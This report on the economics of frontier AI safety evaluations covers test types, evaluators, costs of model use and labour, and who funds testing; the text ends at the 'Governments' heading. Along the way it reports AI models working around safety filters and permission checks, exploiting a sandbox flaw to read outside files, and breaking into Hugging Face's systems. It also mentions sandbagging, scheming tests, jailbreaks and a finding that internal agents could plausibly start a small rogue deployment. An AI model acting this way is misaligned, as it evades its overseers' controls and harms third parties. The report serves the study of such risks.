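# The economics of AI safety evaluations: who pays for testing frontier models, and who benefits

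## What is a safety evaluation, and who takes part in one?

A safety evaluation is a structured test for ways an AI model could cause serious harm. One evaluation might measure whether a model can guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon, and another might measure how often a model misleads the people who supervise it. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, do most of this testing. Non-profit groups, commercial firms and government institutes do the rest, largely with the access the developer agrees to give them.

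The tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks (standard questions and tasks) is no more than a year behind the best. A model can drop out of the frontier as other models improve. The paper bases its definition on capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk.

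### What testers measure

Capability tests measure what a model can do when somebody makes a real effort to get it to perform. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by Britain's AI Security Institute of its first year of testing, describes several methods. The quickest is a large set of questions, with a second model marking the answers against experts' rubrics. In agent tests the model gets software tools and a task of many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find something hidden inside a target computer system. Red-teamers, specialists in the field at issue, probe the model by hand. Slower still is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Uplift studies do not yet have settled rules. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven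 Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft of guidance to public comment in November 2026. (NIST is the US standards agency, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the current administration's name for AI.)

A better prompt, extra training or a new tool can bring out abilities that the testers missed, so a high score is much more informative than a low one. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that, in testing generally, the worst thing evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

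Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users, oversteps its instructions or agrees to help with a crime. This can differ from what the model is able to do, since a model that can write a convincing lie may seldom tell one. Testers must also account for sandbagging, which is when a model does badly on purpose.

Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse certain requests and the separate filters, or classifiers, that block them. People who test safeguards act as attackers. They rephrase a forbidden request, spread it over a long conversation, or search for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, companies typically test in two stages, starting with capability. If the model crosses a danger threshold,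 they add safeguards and test whether the remaining risk is low enough to go on with training or release. A capability result that is too low therefore understates the danger and may also lead the developer to skip the second stage.

An audit examines the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against a standard, with deep access to non-public information. Auditors might read board minutes, interview staff or examine the defences against theft of the model. Tests of the model alone would not show whether its developer monitors it well. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, by this definition, did not yet exist. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest. One of the first examples at that level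 is an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

### One model from training to release

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the developer Anthropic released in September 2026, are a single model with two sets of safeguards. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) follows this model from training to release. Anthropic took snapshots of the model during training and also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Capability testers need such a version because a refusal to answer a question about pathogens doesn't show whether the model could have answered it. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside evaluators tested several versions, and their findings informed the risk ratings and the decision to launch.

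Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon, so the public version got the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In cybersecurity, the model was the strongest Anthropic had released, and the company set its filters with a wider safety margin. Those filters also block some harmless requests, so customers bear part of the burden of a worrying test result.

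The results of the behaviour tests were mixed. The model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more likely than recent ones to assert things it knew to be untrue when its instructions asked for this and the harm looked small. While Anthropic's staff were already using the model, monitoring caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in a very small share of cases. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity and went ahead with the release. It made Fable 5.1 available to the general public, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions in high-risk fields, only to vetted people and organisations.

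The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

### When tests happen, and what they can change

Pre-deployment testing, the work done before a public release, gets most of the attention, but a model can pose risks both earlier and later. UK AISI would ideally test a model when it overtakes the previous best during training, and again after release whenever the developer adds something significant, such as web search. Discoveries elsewhere can also make a new test necessary. If an outsider finds a new way around safeguards, for example, earlier results no longer hold. For a period, sometimes a long one, only the developer's own staff use the model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue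 in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside testing has largely missed the risks of this internal use.

Time limits what evaluators can learn, and the most thorough methods barely fit in the time they usually get. The UK institute estimated early on that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report, while full expert red-teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, and often have only days.

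An evaluation's result can lead the developer to fix the model, delay it, restrict it or release it as planned. Fixes are the best documented. Testing by the British and American government institutes has found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. Restriction is rarer, but Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, because its capabilities had grown so much. For everyone else the effect was closer to a delay, because in June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with added safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields. The developer made the decision in each case, since an outside evaluator can give reasons to hold a model back but has no power to do so.

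Most results reach the public through system cards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues from the evidence to an overall judgment of danger. It redacted some passages of its report on Mythos Preview and promised to show them to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Evaluators sometimes publish their own accounts. The public record still has large gaps. Brundage and colleagues found system cards that mention outside testers without naming them or don't explain how they worked, and the contracts for the tests are nearly always confidential.

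### The parties

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit outside evaluator, is best known for measuring how well models can do AI research on their own. Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues also class as a non-profit, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its users did not set. SecureBio focuses on biological risks, and Irregular, a commercial security firm, focuses on cyberattacks. Most outside evaluators reach a model through an external interface, much as a paying customer would. In 2026 a few began to work inside developers as embedded assessors, with access to internal systems, staff and records. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two cases, in which METR worked at Anthropic in March, then at OpenAI in July and August with Redwood Research, another evaluator.

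Governments bring secret intelligence about weapons and attackers, which private evaluators mostly lack. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began building its testing team in November 2023. Its American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the first wave of institutes concentrated evaluation capacity in a handful of rich countries. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multiyear mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated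 computing power.

Other parties rarely test models but still depend on the results. Business customers want to know whether a model is safe to build on. Insurers need data on risk before they can set a premium, and Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Investors have money at stake. Members of the public may be harmed by a model's failure without having bought or used it.

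In product safety, first-party testing is done by the product's maker, second-party testing by someone with an interest in the product, traditionally the buyer, and third-party testing by someone independent of both. These terms are used more loosely in AI. Some writers call a contractor who works for the developer a second party, while many call any evaluator outside the developer a third party, even if the developer pays them. The Frontier Model Forum uses "third-party" for outsiders who check the developer's own tests, outsiders who apply their own methods, and experts who supplement the developer's team. Experts in the last group are much closer to a second party, so the label "third-party" does not guarantee independence.

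The party that runs a test also doesn't have to be the one that designed it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four sources of new tests: governments alone, governments with contractors, outside groups funded by grants, and AI companies. A developer could run a test that a government wrote, in which case it would not control the test's design but would still make the other decisions.

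### Three ideas from economics

An external harm is damage that someone causes to other people and does not pay for. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got past restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face bore the damage even though it had no part in the test. Any part of the damage that a court or a contract later makes the developer pay for is no longer external.

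A public good is something that many can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who did not pay. Once an evaluator publishes a reliable method for testing whether a model can help to make weapons, every developer and government can use it, regardless of who paid for the work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for this reason that governments should fund the infrastructure of frontier evaluation as they fund other scientific measurement. Evaluations are an imperfect fit, however, because a result becomes a public good only when it is published, and a developer can keep it confidential. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, whose good scores may then reflect memorization, so a test, unlike a standard kilogram, can become less reliable with use.

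AI developers and their customers have unequal information. A developer knows which tests it ran and which it skipped, while a hospital choosing between two models sees only what their makers decided to publish. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which a careful developer pays for safety work, a careless one makes similar claims for less, and buyers cannot tell the two apart. A trustworthy outside test would help buyers tell the difference, if they believed the tester.

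Suppose an outside evaluator spends two weeks testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The test takes staff time, computing power and effort from the developer to arrange access. The developer, a donor or the taxpayer could pay for it. Somebody else may benefit, perhaps a bank that an attack would have hit or a rival developer that borrows the method. How much testing happens is a further question, because the party that controls access to the model, the party with the money and the party at risk are often different.

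## What does it cost to test a frontier model?

Running a frontier model through a standard set of tasks once costs from a few dozen dollars to about ten thousand. This covers only the use of the model and the computers it works on. A safety evaluation also needs staff, purpose-built tasks, people to attempt the same tasks for comparison, outside experts and secure premises. If testing delays a release, the delay may cost the developer more than all of these combined.

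### Model use

Developers charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. An agent test uses many tokens because the model takes many steps on a task and reprocesses its earlier work at each one. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction finance, about 97 percent of the tokens were input, much of which the model had already processed.

The best-known public figures on testing costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that puts agents through shared tests and records what each run costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs over 9 models and 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the cost per task on one of the leaderboard's coding tests ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the agent.

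Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) lists PaperBench as its most expensive test of a single agent. The agent must reproduce the results of twenty machine-learning papers from scratch. Model fees were about $400 a paper, or $8,000 in total, and marking by a second model added $1,320. With computing time, one full evaluation costs about $9,500. These figures are based on the prices of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the cost for a current model would differ.

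Part of the spread in costs comes from the scaffold rather than the model. The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, storing its notes and controlling when it tries again. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent setups, and the choice of scaffold was a leading cause. More expensive agents did not reliably perform better. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another that cost $171 completed 42 percent. An evaluator trying to measure the most a model can do doesn't know in advance which setup will perform best, and may have to pay to test several.

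The cost of testing later models has stayed within the same order of magnitude. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests agents on websites, *EarthVerse* (2026) on Earth science and natural hazards, and *Video2World* (2026) on writing interactive simulations from video. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, prices long office tasks.

| Test | Model | Model fees |
|---|---|---|
| *WebArena-Pro*, 300 tasks | GPT 6.1 Sol | $166 |
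| | Claude Opus 5.5 | $386 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | $689 |
| *EarthVerse*, whole test | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $44 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | $2,502 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | $3,272 |
| *Video2World*, 222 tasks | nine agents together | about $9,700 |
| Artificial Analysis, one office task | Claude Opus 5 | $17.79 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | $22.30 |

These tests measure general skill, but the costs of safety tests with agents add up in the same way. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run on hacking tasks, and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) describes a suite of 71 such tasks with five attempts at each. At $10 per attempt, the suite would cost about $3,550 per model.

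### People, tasks and premises

Hugging Face's totals include model fees, computing time and grading, but not wages, premises or delays, which are harder to price and often cost more.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluator METR, gives an idea of the labour involved. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. To estimate one, METR's staff set up access to the model, try it on practice tasks, choose a scaffold and launch six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. The runs take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. In a separate study of how well agents can speed up the training of a small language model, METR (2026) valued skilled human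 labour at $150 an hour. At that rate, three people working full time for two weeks would cost $36,000, nearly as much as the leaderboard's 21,730 runs.

METR also pays professionals to attempt its tasks so that it can measure how long they take people. One of the original METR paper's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, put the cost of these human baselines at more than $150,000, or roughly $900 for each of the paper's 170 tasks. That figure excludes payments to task writers and the infrastructure for baselining. The author also called building good tasks from scratch "very expensive" but gave no separate figure. The way an evaluator pays can also distort what it measures. The contributor who wrote the post had to recruit a playtester, and both of them earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest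 but remains uneasy about the incentive.

Paying human experts can cost far more than computing, even on a test that uses expensive chips. Hugging Face estimates that one pass by an AI agent through RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems, uses $140 to $840 of computing time. For the human comparison, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, which would cost up to about $85,000 at $150 an hour.

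Evaluators can reuse tasks and baselines only until models get too good for them. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the best models were near the limit of what the larger suite could measure by February. METR now warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer replacement tasks will cost more because people must spend more time completing them to set a baseline. At the same hourly rate, one attempt at a task that takes a professional a month, about 167 hours, would cost $25,000, and a sound baseline needs more than one attempt.

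The cost of expert red-teaming is almost entirely labour. Ten specialists working full-time for three weeks put in 1,200 hours, which costs $180,000 at $150 an hour. Experts in culturing dangerous pathogens may well charge more than programmers.

The cost of an uplift study depends mainly on the number of participants. If 20 percent of people succeed at a task with only a search engine, testers need about 80 people in each group to detect a rise to 40 percent with the model, and about 290 in each to detect a rise to 30 percent. These figures assume the usual statistical standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real effect. If everyone works for two days, the larger study takes more than 9,000 hours of participants' time. More money doesn't solve every problem with such trials. When METR measured how much AI speeds up programmers, some declined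 to take part or held back work they expected AI to accelerate, and METR concluded that its data probably understated the speedup.

Secure premises are mostly a fixed cost, which an evaluator pays before the first test and can spread over later ones. METR needs access controls for unreleased models. For open models, it needs a hosting company that retains no data, so that its tasks stay private. Tests that use secret intelligence or dangerous biological knowledge need much more protection. Anyone who tests hacking skills must also contain the model, which OpenAI failed to do when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A small evaluator has fewer tests over which to spread these costs.

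The cost of delay depends on how much more the new model would have earned than the old one, which the developer keeps selling in the meantime. If a company has sales of $10 billion a year and its next model would raise them by a tenth, each day of delay costs it about $2.7 million in sales and two weeks cost about $38 million, though it may recover some of that later. Such a developer has more reason to worry about delay than about the evaluator's fee.

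### Why one run is not enough

The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for one attempt at each task for each setup. A model's output is partly random, and over a long task a small early difference can decide whether the agent succeeds. Hugging Face calculates that making the results more reliable with eight attempts per task would raise the cost to $320,000. The same multiplication would raise the cost of one PaperBench evaluation from $9,500 to $76,000.

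A single attempt at each task gives little evidence of whether an agent is dependable. In *CFAgentBench*, the agent with the best single-attempt score solved 67 percent of tasks on one try, but only 38 percent on all five tries. If it had had the same 67 percent chance on every task, it would have solved only about 14 percent (0.67⁵) on all five. The actual figure was higher because the agent was dependable on some tasks and failed often on others. METR saw a similar pattern with GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell these groups apart.

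Safety testers often need to know whether a model *ever* does something. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, and a model that misleads its user in one conversation out of a hundred will do so very often if millions of people use it. If a behaviour occurs in 1 percent of runs, a tester has only an 8 percent chance of seeing it in eight runs. A 95 percent chance takes about 300 runs, which would cost about $3,000 for one task at the UK institute's $10 a run.

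Precision is also expensive, because the error due to chance shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts. Spending eight times as much makes a result less than three times as precise, and repeating the test can't correct for badly chosen tasks. Most evaluators settle for a moderate number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues make five under each set of test conditions and count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two succeed, so that one lucky run isn't enough. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused its testing of new models to work on reliability.

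### How much of a test can be cut

Evaluators can save money by dropping questions that provide little information. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't help to rank them. In the statistical model that Ndzomga uses, the information in a task is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of solving it. This peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1.

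Static question sets, in which a model answers each question once, contain thousands of questions, but a few of them account for most of the differences between models. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation needed for HELM, a large 2022 test of language models, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. Another team reduced a test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent.

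Agent tests have much less to cut. They start with only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each one that remains still requires a long, expensive run. The results also depend on the scaffold, so a selection of tasks that works for today's agents may not work for later ones. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier attempts solved. This removes 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, shrinking the tests by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3 (Hugging Face gives 2 to 3.5). Even in the hardest check, on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods put 90 percent of pairs in the right order. The rule doesn't help when few tasks fall in the 30 to 70 percent range, so Ndzomga left one scientific coding test out of the main results.

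These savings are less useful to a safety evaluator than to someone ranking models. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which depends on its absolute score, and Ndzomga found that short versions predict scores much less well than rankings. In one check, the share of variation in scores they explained fell from 90 to 54 percent. The filter also discards tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, even though success on one of them may be the first sign of a new danger.

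Another approach is to stop runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed and halts the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three agent benchmarks, this saved many steps and tokens while leaving rankings and success rates largely unchanged. The method would need careful checking before being used in hacking tests, because it might stop runs that would eventually succeed. AISI found that about 8 percent of its tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

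Tests that involve training a model hardly shrink. The Well, a collection of scientific datasets, is the clearest case in Hugging Face's account. To evaluate one new model design, researchers train it for 12 hours on each of 16 datasets at five settings. That makes 80 training runs and 960 hours on a high-end chip, or about $2,400. They can't skip the training because they want to measure the quality of the trained model. Tests of whether AI can do AI research have the same difficulty, because the agent must run experiments to find out whether its ideas work. In METR's study of agents that tried to speed up training, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less.

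### Cheaper and dearer at the same time

The price of testing a fixed level of ability falls quickly. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that performance just short of the best had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 on the firm's index and cost $1.04 a task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

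The newest abilities cost more to test, mainly because they show up on longer tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the number of tokens an agent needs for hacking and software tasks with the time a skilled person needs. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

*MirrorCode*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test in which a model must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, a job that would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI runs each of 30 tasks three times. If all 90 runs cost as much as the toolkit did, testing one model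 would cost about $22,600.

Models also do better on the same task when given more computation. In its hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

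An evaluator who gives a model too few tokens underestimates what it can do, and the error is growing because newer models make better use of additional tokens. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest hacking tasks that the best models could reliably do rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. The upward trend across the past year's models was also about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit.

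Larger token budgets are not always worth the money. McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to 10 million tokens per question on a medical test that usually allows 16,000, and scores rose by only 0.3 points. Nearly doubling an already generous limit on a software test also added 0.3 points. On hard mathematics, ten times the usual budget added about 12 points on average, but the gain varied greatly between models. Extra computation seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. For difficult hacking tasks, the security firm Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is so tight that few attempts succeed, falls as the limit rises, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

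Repeating last year's test on this year's models should therefore cost less, while finding the limits of what the newest model can do should cost more. Cottier guessed in May 2025 that thorough and timely testing of new abilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. The argument for paying is that the price of a newly discovered ability soon drops. An expensive test gives people time to prepare for a skill that only a well-funded tester can bring out today but that may be available to almost anyone a year later.

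### Who can afford it

Running tests costs a developer little. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, which may be low for the largest models of 2026. The $320,000 sweep, which covers nine models, would be 0.3 to 0.6 percent of that. The company with sales of $10 billion a year takes in $320,000 every 17 minutes. A developer that tests its own model also pays only for the computing, not the profit margin in the list price. Testing many snapshots during training costs more. For small models, evaluating every snapshot can cost more than the training did, but a frontier developer's testing costs are still far below its training costs.

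Outsiders pay the list price unless the developer gives them free or discounted access. Hugging Face calculates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts each, would cost more than $150,000, which is more than most university groups can afford. Because many groups could not afford the full test, OpenAI, which built PaperBench, made a cheaper version that checks only the code. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test, ran the most expensive models through coding subscriptions at about $220 a month, and suggests that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much.

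Hugging Face also counts government AI safety institutes among the evaluators that run out of money before they run out of technical options. The claim seems doubtful for the British institute, which has run hacking tests with more than 100 million tokens per attempt. It is more plausible for the American institute, since a single $320,000 sweep would use 3 percent of its $10 million in annual funding, and more plausible still for Kenya's, which has no publicly documented dedicated computing power.

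The cost of tokens is only one limit on testing. METR says it lacks the capacity to test every notable release, and by the summer of 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Testing groups could save some money by sharing records of runs that several of them now pay for separately, but someone would still have to build the tasks and check for cheating.

Cheap models with openly published weights cost the least to test. On *EarthVerse*, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 74 and cost $44 to test, while Claude Fable 5 scored 85 and cost $3,272. A university group could test DeepSeek V4 Flash more than seventy times for the price of testing Claude Fable 5 once. New dangers are likely to appear first in the more capable model, which the group is less able to afford to test.

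## Who pays for testing today?

Developers pay for most of the testing on the public record because they do most of it themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the fullest count. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and matches each one to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 percent were internal. The other 166 or so average roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators work with several developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help to test.

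Outside evaluators get most of their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some concentration would appear even if evaluators and funders were matched at random. If twenty evaluators each drew one funder at random from a list of twenty, about seven funders would have no evaluator, and the most popular would usually have three or four. The researchers therefore compared the actual funding pattern with random allocation and found it significantly more concentrated, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, which may simply be that few donors are interested in the subject.

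These figures count tests rather than spending. A question set that runs overnight and a red-teaming exercise that takes three weeks each count as one test, so developers' share of the spending could be well above or below 68 percent. The researchers could also see only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed fees from developers would make outside testing look less dependent on them than it is, and unnamed small donors would make the funding look more concentrated. Tests that developers run but leave out of their system cards are not counted, so the internal share of all testing is probably higher than 68 percent.

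### Developers

Developers pay for internal tests out of sales and investors' money, as they do for the rest of their research. System cards list the tests but not what they cost. More is known about what developers give outside testers, which may be a fee, free use of a model, or a desk and a laptop.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, charges fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work, as in older industries, and Apollo asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. It accepts no pay that depends on the result, and no grants or investment from companies it tests.

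METR takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all supplied tokens and access. The tokens for a single test need not be worth much. The roughly 1,000 runs behind one of METR's time horizons would cost about $10,000 at the $10 a run that the UK institute reported for hacking tasks. Access to an unreleased model is harder to value because no one can buy it.

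Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has arranged to work inside OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the lab nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI will cover the computing, provide devices and a temporary workspace, and decide whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests.

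Developers influence what outsiders test mainly through scope and timing. Late access rules out slower methods, such as uplift studies, whoever pays for them. Developers may also decide whether to involve outsiders at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' safety policies, gave OpenAI 25 percent on third-party replication of its evaluations. OpenAI's policy provides for independent testing only if the company thinks a release warrants a deeper look, and only "when available and feasible". An internal advisory group can also ask for outside tests as part of a closer examination, but OpenAI's leadership has discretion over that too.

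*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 outside sources, and added interviews with developers. It found that developers' reporting on matters such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining in some areas, including the environment. Outsiders can test a released model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't easily measure how much electricity its training used. If the developer stops reporting that figure, outsiders would struggle to supply it even with a donor's money.

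Legislation is creating another source of fees. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Auditors will then have paid work even in years when a developer would rather not hire one.

### Philanthropy

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR. METR was still appealing for funds for all its main lines of work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

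Donors responded on a much larger scale in 2026. METR announced in a funding note in its *Updates* on 14 August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is four times its share of the Audacious money and seven times what the American government's institute gets in a year, though donors often pay out a commitment over several years. METR plans to spend the money on studying what models can do on their own, tracking whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, evaluating the systems that monitor AI agents, assessing risks at companies and investigating incidents.

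METR needs time to turn donations into tests because it has to find people first. Between March and June 2026, it used donations to hire researchers, some from leading doctoral programmes, and to take on several of its contractors full-time. That summer, it still lacked the capacity to test every notable release.

METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR has enough donors that it could probably survive losing any one of the smaller ones, although it does not publish how much each has given.

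Epoch AI, which builds and runs tests of what models can do, depends much more on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $22.7 million in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. Its listed grants since June 2022 total $47.8 million, and all other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, so it supplied about 96 percent of the listed total. Epoch AI's dependence is somewhat lower than that, because the list omits small gifts and the group also earns money from contracts.

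One of those grants, made in July 2026, was $600,000 for computing, which is small compared with Epoch AI's other grants. A donor can therefore pay for model use in place of the developer, but no donor can buy early access to an unreleased model in the same way.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits and studies what standards they should follow, but does not carry them out. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded it after seven years at OpenAI. When AVERI launched in January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That goal works out at about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads, which is a useful guide to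 what specialist work in this field costs.

AVERI accepts some money that METR would turn down. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "would love to see more accountability". Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, writes standards for AI and sells insurance against its risks, so it stands to gain if audits become common.

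These lists show the overlap between funders that the ICML study measured. Coefficient Giving supports both Epoch AI and AVERI, and it helped to launch Apollo Research under its old name, Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Schmidt Sciences has given to METR and Epoch AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the same two, directly or through its recommendations. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, is listed as a donor to METR and AVERI. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding testing, Epoch AI would be in serious financial trouble and AVERI would have a funding gap at the same time.

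Donors can also influence which subjects evaluators work on. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy argued that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play. It offered grants from $200,000 to $5 million and set a higher bar for for-profit companies. Among other problems, it said that people understand little about how extra training or a new scaffold changes a model's performance, and that outsiders have trouble getting access to models, which tighter security will make harder. Other donors have narrower interests. Sentinel Bio gave Epoch AI $165,000 over two years to follow AI models in biology.

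Most of this money goes to research on advanced capabilities and severe risks, which is what the donors care about. An evaluator who wanted to test whether models treat job applicants fairly would find few grants in these lists to apply for. But much of the money is general support, so evaluators can choose their own projects. METR argues that independent funding has been crucial to its ability to pursue the most promising research.

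METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 is a good example of work that testing tied to model releases would not have produced. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than the usual assessment of one model at launch. Donors paid for the work, but METR also needed the four developers' consent.

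### Governments

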